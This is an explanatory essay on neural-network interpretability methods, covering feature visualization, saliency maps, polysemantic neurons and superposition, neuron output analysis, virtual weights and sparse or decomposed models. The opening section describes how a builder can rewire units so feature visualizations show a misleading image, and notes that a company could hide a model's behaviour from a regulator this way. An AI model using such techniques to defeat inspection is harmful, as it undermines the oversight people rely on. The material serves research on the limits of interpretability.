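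Their "fooling circuit" makes a unit respond to feathers in photographs while its feature visualization shows a doughnut. It uses the network's existing feather unit, with activation *F*, and doughnut unit, with activation *D*. A small added classifier outputs *E* = 1 for photographs and *E* = 0 for the images that occur during feature visualization. This is an easy distinction, because those images start as noise and never come to look like photographs. With a large constant *k*, the new unit can be written as

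*A* = ReLU(*D* − *kE*) + ReLU(*F* − *k*(1 − *E*)).

For a photograph, the first term is *D* − *k*, which is far below zero, so the ReLU sets it to zero and *A* = *F*. During feature visualization, the second term is zero and *A* = *D*. The gradient then flows only through the doughnut unit, and the search produces an image of a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues replaced every output unit of GoogLeNet in this way and could assign any pictures they liked, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7% because the added classifier was right 99.5% of the time.

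A second method needs no classifier, because synthesized images usually cause much higher activations than any photograph does. The researchers added a term to each unit that is zero for photographs and becomes positive only when the activation exceeds the range photographs produce. In one layer of ResNet-50, this made the pictures for all 512 units nearly identical without changing the accuracy.

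Both methods require access to the weights and an intention to deceive. Geirhos and colleagues used an ordinary GoogLeNet to test whether unaltered networks also treat feature visualizations and photographs differently. For each class, they measured how similar the activations throughout the network for a feature visualization were to those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the results so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a synthesized cat and a photographed pizza were about equally similar to a photographed cat in the activations they produced.

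The similarity rose in the last third. Some rise is expected, because both images strongly activate the same output unit. The mismatch extended from the early layers into middle layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects. A mismatch in the early layers alone might be harmless, since a cat can have an unusual texture and still be a cat. The result is good evidence that these pictures do not show how the network usually recognizes a cat. It covers only one network, one visualization method and output units, so it provides less evidence about units inside the network.

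### What the highest and lowest points can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that better optimization cannot remove. They treat a unit as a function *f* from images to activations, with all pixels and activations between 0 and 1. The viewer receives the exact images with the highest and lowest activation, along with those two values, and has to predict *f* for every other image. In one respect, this gives the viewer better information than they might get in practice, since a real search may stop at a lower peak.

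A viewer who ignores the images and always guesses the midpoint between a unit's highest and lowest values is never off by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no way of reading the images can guarantee a smaller error. For every unit, there is another with the same highest and lowest values, produced by the same images, and any prediction rule is off by at least half the range on some image for one of the two units.

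Two pixels are enough to show the idea. Consider these units:

*g* = 0.1 + 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂

*h* = 0.9 + 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂

*g* and *h* both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1), so their feature visualizations are identical. For an all-white image, (1, 1), *g* is 0.9 and *h* is 0.1. Even a viewer who knew that the unit was a weighted sum could not tell from the visualizations which of these responses to expect.

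The result holds for neural networks in general, for networks trained in the usual way by minimizing the average loss on examples, and for several simpler kinds of function. In most of these cases, the viewer can't even be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees exist for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input. If the viewer knows that the activation can change only slowly from one image to the next, they may at least be able to tell reliably which extreme is closer.

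The proof rules out only a guarantee. It shows that misleading pairs of units exist, but not how often training produces them, and it considers only the worst image for each prediction rule. It also assumes that the viewer has no photographs and doesn't know what trained units tend to be like. A method that fails in this worst case can still help with ordinary networks, and the human experiments show that this one does, since 72% or 82% is well above guessing even if elimination accounts for part of it. Geirhos and colleagues themselves call feature visualization useful and recommend it, together with photographs, for exploration but not for confirming a hypothesis.

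How much feature visualizations help viewers on ordinary networks depends heavily on the images being predicted. In the experiments described so far, the two photographs came from the very top and bottom of a unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues made the 2023 task slightly harder for two networks by using photographs around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very highest. Scores with feature visualizations fell close to chance, and scores with photographs also dropped sharply. Most of a unit's responses to ordinary inputs are weaker than these, so a picture of what activates it most covers only a small part of its behaviour, even when no one is trying to deceive the viewer.

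The worst case matters more when a network's builder has something to hide. For example, a company could alter a model before a regulator inspected it with feature visualizations.

### Why people trusted maps that ignored the weights

In the randomization test described in the first section, some saliency maps hardly changed when random numbers replaced the trained weights. Adebayo and colleagues also explained why such maps can still look sensible.

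The simplest map is the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. For the six-weight network and the input (2, 1), the output is 2.5x₁ − x₂, so the map is (2.5, −1). Because these numbers come entirely from the weights, different weights give a different map, so plain gradients pass the test.

Several other methods, including integrated gradients, roughly multiply this gradient by the input. In the example, this gives (5, −1), which conveniently adds up to the output, 4. But a pixel with the value zero gets zero whatever the weights are. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, only the digit's pixels can have nonzero values in the map, so its shape appears even if the network is random. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the image and replaced the gradient with random numbers, the structure of the image still dominated the map. This is why the bird stayed recognizable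 in the integrated-gradients maps even after the signs were scrambled.

Guided Backpropagation, one of the methods that failed outright, changes the gradient calculation by discarding negative values at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work that found it partly reconstructs the input image. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, and edges can appear even in the gradient of a very small untrained network. Suppose the network slides one 3×3 filter across an image, applies ReLU at each position, and adds up the results. The gradient for a pixel is then the sum of the filter weights that connect it to neighbouring positions where the ReLU is active. Inside an evenly coloured area, the same positions are active around every pixel, so the map is flat. Near an edge, the set of active positions can change, and the map changes with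 it, so even a filter of random numbers can outline the objects in a photograph.

Viewers usually know what the photograph shows, so an outline of a bird can seem to confirm that the network recognized the bird by its shape. Adebayo and colleagues describe this as a risk of confirmation bias. In their test with shuffled labels, the networks memorized more than 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a digit as evidence for the network's answer, although the network had learned no connection between the digit's shape and its correct label.

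Comparing the map with one from a randomized network reveals the problem. Looking more carefully at the original map alone would not have, because the same outline would have been plausible for a good network. Researchers still use this comparison to check new methods. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomized an image classifier called HiT layer by layer and found that its saliency maps changed substantially.

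## The neuron that responded to cats and cars

Feature visualizations of neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) showed a mixture of cats, foxes and cars. The neuron became the best-known example of one with several unrelated meanings and helped convince many researchers that single neurons were the wrong thing to look at. In October 2026, one of the people who had made it famous argued that they had misread it.

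Much of the evidence about neurons like this comes from top-activating examples. A researcher runs the network on a large collection of inputs, records the neuron's activation on each, and shows the few inputs with the highest values. These are photographs for an image network and passages of text for a language model. Because they are real inputs, they can reveal a second kind of thing that activates the neuron in practice.

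In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that the neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They ruled out the possibility that it was detecting a subtle feature common to all three, because its feature visualizations contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major obstacle to reading a network's weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

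The researchers had more evidence for their claim that certain other neurons detect curves. They also checked photographs that activate these neurons only moderately, drew artificial curves at many angles, and rotated photographs until one neuron stopped responding and the next became active. They also built a replacement by setting its weights by hand.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

*Zoom In* suggested that polysemantic neurons come from superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

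Suppose two units have to represent three concepts: cats, cars and teapots. Each concept gets a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. A cat sets the two units to (0.87, 0.5), a car to (−0.87, 0.5) and a teapot to (0, −1). If a photograph shows several of these things, their values add up.

To detect cats, a later unit multiplies the two values by 0.87 and 0.5, adds the results and applies ReLU. For a photograph of a cat, this gives 0.87² + 0.5² ≈ 1. For a car, the sum is −0.87² + 0.5² ≈ −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The detectors for cars and teapots do the same with their own directions.

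| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat detector | Car detector | Teapot detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Teapot | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly for one object at a time. When two are present, their detectors each give half the right value, and when all three are present, the values cancel to zero. Superposition is therefore useful only when concepts rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts occurred often, the networks kept the two most important ones and gave each its own dimension. When the concepts were rare, the networks could represent more of them, with some interference. A space with many dimensions has room for far more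 directions than it has dimensions, with hardly any overlap between them.

Sorting photographs of single objects by the value of unit 2 would put cats and cars in a tie at the top. They tie only because of where their spokes happen to lie. Rotating the whole wheel and the detectors' directions by a quarter turn would leave the detectors just as accurate, but unit 2 would then be 0.87 for cats and −0.87 for cars. If networks really work like this, researchers learn almost nothing from the set of things that activate a neuron, and they have to find the directions before they can study anything else.

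### The same neuron on different texts

The top examples also depend on the collection of images they are drawn from. For unit 2, they would all be cats if the collection were an album of pets, and all cars if it were a car dealer's catalogue. Either set would look like good evidence that the unit has one clear meaning.

Bolukbasi and colleagues reported this problem in 2021 for BERT, the language model from the dead-salmon experiment. A neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset they used to display it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list the finding among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons. The display makes a neuron look simpler than it is, which is a different problem from the one about cats and cars.

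Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped that each feature would have a single meaning even where the neurons did not. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons were just as sparse as autoencoder features when used as building blocks for circuits, the sets of connected units that produce a particular behaviour.

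### Rereading the original evidence

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata describes the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis.

*Zoom In* presented one circuit as an example of superposition. In it, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and its discoverers supposed that later neurons could recover the car feature, as the detectors do in the teapot example. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses that combination of neurons, so there is little reason to think the network was storing the car feature there. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure, which means the original support for a widely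 held view about neural networks came from a single case.

The cat-and-car neuron also has a new explanation. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars, the kind of shared feature that *Zoom In* had ruled out. Unlike the earlier explanation, this one predicts that a bare V on a plain background should activate the neuron, and that a car photographed from an angle that hides the V should not. It would also have to account for the neuron's response to furry legs. Artificial drawings, like the ones *Zoom In* used for curves, would be an easy way to test these predictions.

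Cammarata's retraining experiments are better evidence than reinterpreting one neuron. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons can't by itself explain why the original ones were hard to interpret, because the improved network had no more of them.

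Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and in larger networks that neuron split into several for specific kinds. Under the superposition account, neurons in smaller networks should instead have combined more unrelated things. Calling a neuron "easily interpretable" is still a judgement, though, and viewers can be confident and wrong, as they were with DINOv2. Asking viewers to predict the retrained neurons' responses would make the percentages more convincing.

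Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which in such models is the product of two numbers and can be positive or negative. The audits count the two signs separately, so a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative would count as two poles with one job each.

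Earlier figures were far lower. In 2023, the median neuron of a small one-layer language model scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The models, tools and criteria have all changed, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

The criteria matter because "one main job" can be interpreted broadly. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Another neuron first responded to the letter pair "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Someone shown only "iy" and "do it yourself" would see no connection between them. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization, an idea that first appeared in a 2021 paper Cammarata co-wrote. Cammarata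 has since watched neurons develop during training, which makes the middle step visible.

Almost any two things can be linked by a chain of small steps, so no neuron could count against the idea unless we limit what counts as a step. We can use checkpoints to set that limit. If "do it yourself" had appeared before "diy", or with no intermediate step at all, the explanation would be wrong for that neuron.

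Other researchers quickly objected. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the essay. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be about right, because a short label for every neuron would not explain how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

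### What a neuron writes

A display of top examples shows what makes a neuron active, but not what the neuron does next. In a transformer, the neurons are in blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), between the attention layers. Each neuron has a fixed list of outgoing weights, called its output vector. The model multiplies this vector by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that later layers read and add to. Researchers say the neuron "writes" to the stream.

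Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, examined this output side. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, is active in a passage about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both passages, it makes the word "John" more likely to come next. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron looks as arbitrary as one for cats and cars, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John.

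Cammarata ran into the same problem with the *Titanic* neuron. Many of its supposedly unrelated examples were passages in which the next word was "boat", and the labelling tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They checked their readings of neurons by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, so the figure rests on experiments as well as plausible labels. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

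The 1% figure doesn't contradict the observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because it measures what neurons write. The John neuron responds to unrelated inputs but writes only "John". One could argue about whether "John" is a single concept, since a password cracker and an evangelist share only the name. The name is what matters for predicting the model's next word, but this neuron alone wouldn't show whether the model is dealing with computer security or the Bible.

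Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons are useful in practice in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons by their inputs and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

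Superposition could still occur elsewhere in a transformer. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The two units in the teapot example resemble the residual stream more than neurons, because they only add values and have no ReLU of their own.

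*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), an Anthropic study of connections that don't help the model, still starts from the older view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context.

### How many neurons matter at once

Top examples summarize a neuron fairly only if its weaker activations do little. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer's neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. For every token, the researchers kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9%.

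They also traced which earlier units drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and sorted its activations into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

Next, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron's behaviour. Given a description, another model acting as judge could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, much like choosing between photographs from the two ends of a unit's range. It would be harder to tell the activating passages from ones on the same subject that leave the neuron inactive.

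In a more demanding experiment, the researchers ablated a neuron and then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description alone. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have undone. Text written to fit the descriptions also activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are much stronger evidence than a convincing display, because they tested whether the descriptions could be used to predict or cause activations.

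According to Tigges and colleagues, most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This partly justifies looking at strong activations, but in a collection of 10 billion tokens, the top 3% amounts to 300 million, and a typical display shows only the ten or twenty passages with the strongest activations. A random sample from the whole top 3% would better show what the neuron usually does when it has a large influence.

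The sparsity figures come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they use all their neurons for every token.

| Family of dense models | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
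|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in all four families. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Larger models are therefore sparser in relative terms, as Goodfire's result would suggest. But the total number of neurons in Gemma 3 grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed to account for one prediction still rose steeply, to 286,000. No person could examine that many neurons for each token, even if every neuron were easy to understand.

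That argument is about how many neurons are active. It doesn't affect the 90% estimate, because many neurons can be active at once while each has one main job. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the estimate. The count may also overstate the work of explaining a particular prediction, since it is based on ranking neurons by activation strength rather than by their effect on that prediction. inneratom-ai credits earlier work with showing that circuits built from neurons can be both small and faithful to the model.

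Two of inneratom-ai's other results bear more directly on Goodfire's claim. The 7.8% figure excludes a "shared expert" that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. If the shared expert's neurons are included, the Tigges rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough to stay within the same loss. The model is still sparse by either count, but less so than the 7.8% figure suggests.

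The other result is that the router can make neurons look selective by limiting which tokens they receive. If an expert received only tokens from computer code, every top example for its neurons would be code, whatever the neurons computed. inneratom-ai found that neurons inside experts look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity in those two models therefore came from the sorting. It is unknown whether this holds for Goodfire's model, because its router depends much less on which token it receives.

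### Which texts the examples come from

The router problem is a version of the one that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, where the choice of inputs affects what a neuron seems to mean. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises it for the Goodfire work as a whole, asking which prompts and documents produced the results. The post contains no experiment, but the BERT result is a good reason to take the question seriously.

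It proposes further tests on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, strings known to make models behave oddly, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). It also suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

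These cases could behave very differently from ordinary text without affecting the sparsity results, because the 2.9% is an average over many tokens. If jailbreaks made up one token in 100,000, removing the weak activations could double the loss on each of those tokens and raise the average by only about a thousandth of a percent.

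## Reading the connections between hidden units

A weight in the first layer can be matched to a pixel or a cell of a game board, but a weight between two hidden units is hard to interpret without knowing what those units respond to. Knowing that neuron 17 in one layer connects to neuron 204 in the next with a weight of 0.3 tells a reader almost nothing, because the numbering is arbitrary. If neuron 17 responds to wheels and neuron 204 to cars, the same weight suggests that the network treats wheels as evidence for cars, though this interpretation is only as reliable as the labels given to the two neurons.

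*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) compares reading the connections between hidden units to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the machine instructions, and the neurons to the places where the program stores intermediate values. A programmer reading the instructions has to invent a name for each value to keep track of it. Voss and colleagues used feature visualizations as automatic names for neurons.

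### Labelling both ends

Voss and colleagues worked on InceptionV1, the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron. Each neuron takes input from a small patch of positions in the previous layer, and from many channels at each position. The connection from one channel to another is therefore a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. They drew this grid as a heatmap, with a feature visualization of the input channel at one end and of the output channel at the other. They usually started with the input channels that had the largest weights.

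They also combined all the input channels at one position and synthesized a single image from them. For a car neuron, the images showed windows at the upper positions and wheels at the lower ones. These images give a quick overview of a neuron, but they can't show that one position responds to several very different things.

Hidden weights show some structure even without labels. Voss and colleagues compressed the input channels into three factors and drew these in red, green and blue, which turned each neuron's weights into a small colour image. The images had clear spatial patterns. In the last few layers of networks that end by averaging over all positions, the patterns were horizontal bands. Such images can confirm that a neuron has learned something, but Voss and colleagues noted that viewers can't learn much from them about what the weights do in the larger network.

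Sometimes the informative connection is between neurons several layers apart. To draw it, Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights along the route between them and called the result expanded weights. If A connects to B with a weight of 2 and B to C with a weight of 3, the expanded weight from A to C is 6. If there are several routes from A to C, their products are added. One neuron's direct inputs were detectors that distinguish black and white from colour. Its expanded weights, one layer further back, showed more simply that it responds to an absence of colour in the centre.

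Expanded weights ignore the ReLUs between layers, which can hide a real connection. Suppose *l* and *r* measure how fine the texture is on the left and right of a patch. One neuron computes ReLU(*l* − *r*), another computes ReLU(*r* − *l*), and a boundary detector adds the two. With fine texture only on the left (*l* = 1, *r* = 0), the detector's activation is 1. But the expanded weight from *l* is 1 − 1 = 0, and the weight from *r* is also 0, so in a picture of these weights, texture would appear to have no effect on the detector. Voss and colleagues found the same cancellation in a real boundary detector in InceptionV1.

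### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

The best results from labelled weights concern InceptionV1's curve detectors, a family of neurons that each respond to curves in one orientation. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues showed the weights that connect early, cruder curve detectors to later ones. When the two detectors respond to the same orientation, the positive weights between them form a curve, so the later neuron activates when short pieces of curve line up along it. The weights from early detectors for the opposite orientation are negative.

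*Curve Circuits* (2021) tested its reading of these weights by building a new network. The researchers set the new network's weights by hand to follow the algorithm they had found, then gave it and the trained network artificial curves with a range of radii and orientations. The hand-built neurons' activations approximated those of the trained ones.

A mistaken reading would be unlikely to produce a working set of curve detectors, so this is much stronger evidence than a labelled diagram. It shows that the algorithm is enough to produce the behaviour on drawn curves. The trained neurons might still do other things on photographs, and because the match is approximate, the small weights that the researchers left out might also matter. Voss and colleagues said they did not know how much the many small weights contribute. They looked at the largest ones because they did not have time to look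 at them all.

Curves are also a favourable case because anyone can draw one at a chosen angle, and the weights form a recognizable shape. Viewers have neither of these aids when they read connections between words.

### A large weight that only does harm

Most pairs of units in a transformer have no single weight connecting them. Instead, one unit adds its output vector to the residual stream, and another multiplies the stream by its own weights. To find the effect of the first unit on the second, researchers multiply each entry of the output vector by the matching weight and add up the results. They call this sum a virtual weight. If the first unit's output vector is (1, 0.5) and the second unit's weights are (0.6, −0.2), the virtual weight is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

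Some virtual weights exist only because the stream has too few dimensions. In the teapot example from the previous section, multiplying the cat direction by the car detector's weights gives −0.5. A cat in a photograph isn't evidence against a car, but three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other, so the product can't be zero for every pair. Turner and colleagues call this an interference weight, meaning a connection through the residual stream that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

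To find such weights in a real model, they trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English text and computer code. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, which share a residual stream of 256 numbers. They replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the MLP's output using only a few features at a time. Then they calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. There were about 331 million, more than a hundred times the model's parameter count.

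One of their examples is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The model has reached the token "IN" and has to predict "E". Its score for each candidate token is the sum of three contributions, from the current token and its position, from attention, and from the MLP. The first is highest for "Mrs", the second for "ely" and the third for "ATION", which would make the word ACETYLCHOLINATION. Only "E" gets a fairly high score from all three.

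The largest virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever the weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Training would probably not have made this weight so large if it could have set it separately from the others.

Both ends of the connection in this case are pieces of text, so there is no doubt about the labels. The result also doesn't depend on how well the transcoder works. A viewer could label both ends correctly, pick the largest weight, and still end up with a connection whose removal would improve the model.

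### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured the effectiveness and helpfulness of virtual weights, in addition to their size. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, in either direction. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises, on average, when the weight is ablated. A weight with negative helpfulness is harmful, since the model does better without it.

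They estimated effectiveness as

½ · (average over the text of Var*ₚ*(*a*)),

where *a* is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the candidates' scores, and Var*ₚ* is the variance of that list when each candidate counts in proportion to its probability *p*. If a weight adds an amount *c* to the score of just one token, the variance is *c*²*p*(1 − *p*).

This explains why a large weight can have little effect. Suppose one weight adds 5 to the score of a token whose probability is one in a million, and another adds 2 to the score of a token whose probability is 0.2. The first has an effectiveness of about 0.00001 in that context, and the second 0.32. The weight from "IN" to "utions" resembles the first. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other contributions keep the probability of "utions" low. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights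 from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, followed by other capital letters that could plausibly continue a word.

Sorting by size can still work. One feature was active on Chinese text, and its largest weights pointed to the East Asian full stop and to bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights made tokens such as "European" less likely. These large weights were helpful, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changed the list. For another feature, active mostly at the ends of French words, the largest weights pointed to Arabic script and were useless or harmful. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so a viewer can't tell from size alone whether a weight is helpful or harmful.

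A third feature shows how the largest weights can suggest a wrong explanation. It is strongly active only on line breaks in repetitive blocks of code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, as if it tracked position. The weight from the line-break token is small. The position weights matter little because a second route through attention carries almost exactly the opposite signal, so the two add up to a nearly constant amount. Attention also supplies the information that the text is code. The direct weights from spaces and other blank tokens are strongly negative and rank near the top by effectiveness. They keep the feature from becoming strongly active on those tokens.

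Effectiveness does not completely separate helpful weights from harmful ones. Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness. The most effective weights were all helpful, and the least effective made almost no difference. In between, helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

### How much can be thrown away

If most virtual weights are useless, deleting them could leave fewer to read. Removing the 70% with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only about 0.01, which means the model gave the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by about 0.07. Deleting the smallest weights first raised the loss far more, which is further evidence that a weight's size is a poor guide to its usefulness.

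But 15% of 331 million is about 50 million weights, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Deleting 99% of the 331 million would leave roughly the original number, but the model performed much worse at that point. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights helped on average, though many helped very little. Turner and colleagues estimated that the most helpful 2.4% would preserve 90% of the total benefit, if the benefits add up. Finding those weights requires measuring how much each one helps, which takes a lot of computation even for this tiny model.

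The exact shares may not carry over to larger models. This model has a single layer and was trained on about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. More training might have removed some of the harmful connections. Turner and colleagues suspect that the main problem is the choice of units, and that researchers could describe the same model with fewer connections if they used units such as languages or parts of speech instead of single tokens.

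### Training a network with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by training transformers with very few nonzero weights. They trained the models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept across many units.

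They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. At the same level of performance, these circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary models with a similar overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model needed these parts.

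The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to draw in full. Early in the network, one signal marks any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the quoted text, where it determines the closing mark. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which this task uses 9.

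The researchers used a circuit for closing lists to predict when the model would make mistakes. In Python, a list inside another list ends with two closing brackets. The model detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If an opening bracket counts as 1 and any other token as 0, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give only 0.05, less than a single bracket in 10. Long nested lists should therefore cause errors, and the complete model did stop predicting the second closing bracket when lists became long. Extra opening brackets in earlier lines made it predict two closing brackets when only one was needed.

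The circuit diagram therefore passed the prediction test from the first section, though this is only one circuit. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks because their circuits looked simple and examined them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per task. Some of the units also had other meanings in ordinary code outside the task.

According to Turner and colleagues, Drori repeated the weight-sparse experiment and found that the resulting circuits could misrepresent the model's computation even though they were small and easy to interpret. Making a circuit as small as possible can therefore favour a simple but inaccurate explanation.

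Gao and colleagues also describe weight-sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think these models are unlikely ever to match the best ones. They had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The circuits explain only the sparse model, and an ordinary model might do the same task differently. In preliminary work, the group trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with added layers that translate between the activations of the two.

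### Splitting the weights of an existing model

Parameter decomposition starts from a trained model. In a summary for general readers, Goodfire says it works on weights because reading a model's activations does not immediately explain the computations that produced them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent measures the activations along one direction and writes the result along another.

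There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum, so Braun and colleagues trained the pieces to meet three conditions. The pieces should add up to the original weights, only a few should be necessary for any particular input, and removing the unnecessary ones, fully or partly and in any combination, should not change the output much.

The condition about combinations rules out cases where pieces seem unnecessary only because they cancel out. Suppose two pieces contribute +5 and −5 to the same score. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unnecessary pieces at once would wrongly count both as unnecessary. Removing just one changes the score by 5. To find such cases, the training procedure searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage, which is why Braun and colleagues call the method adversarial.

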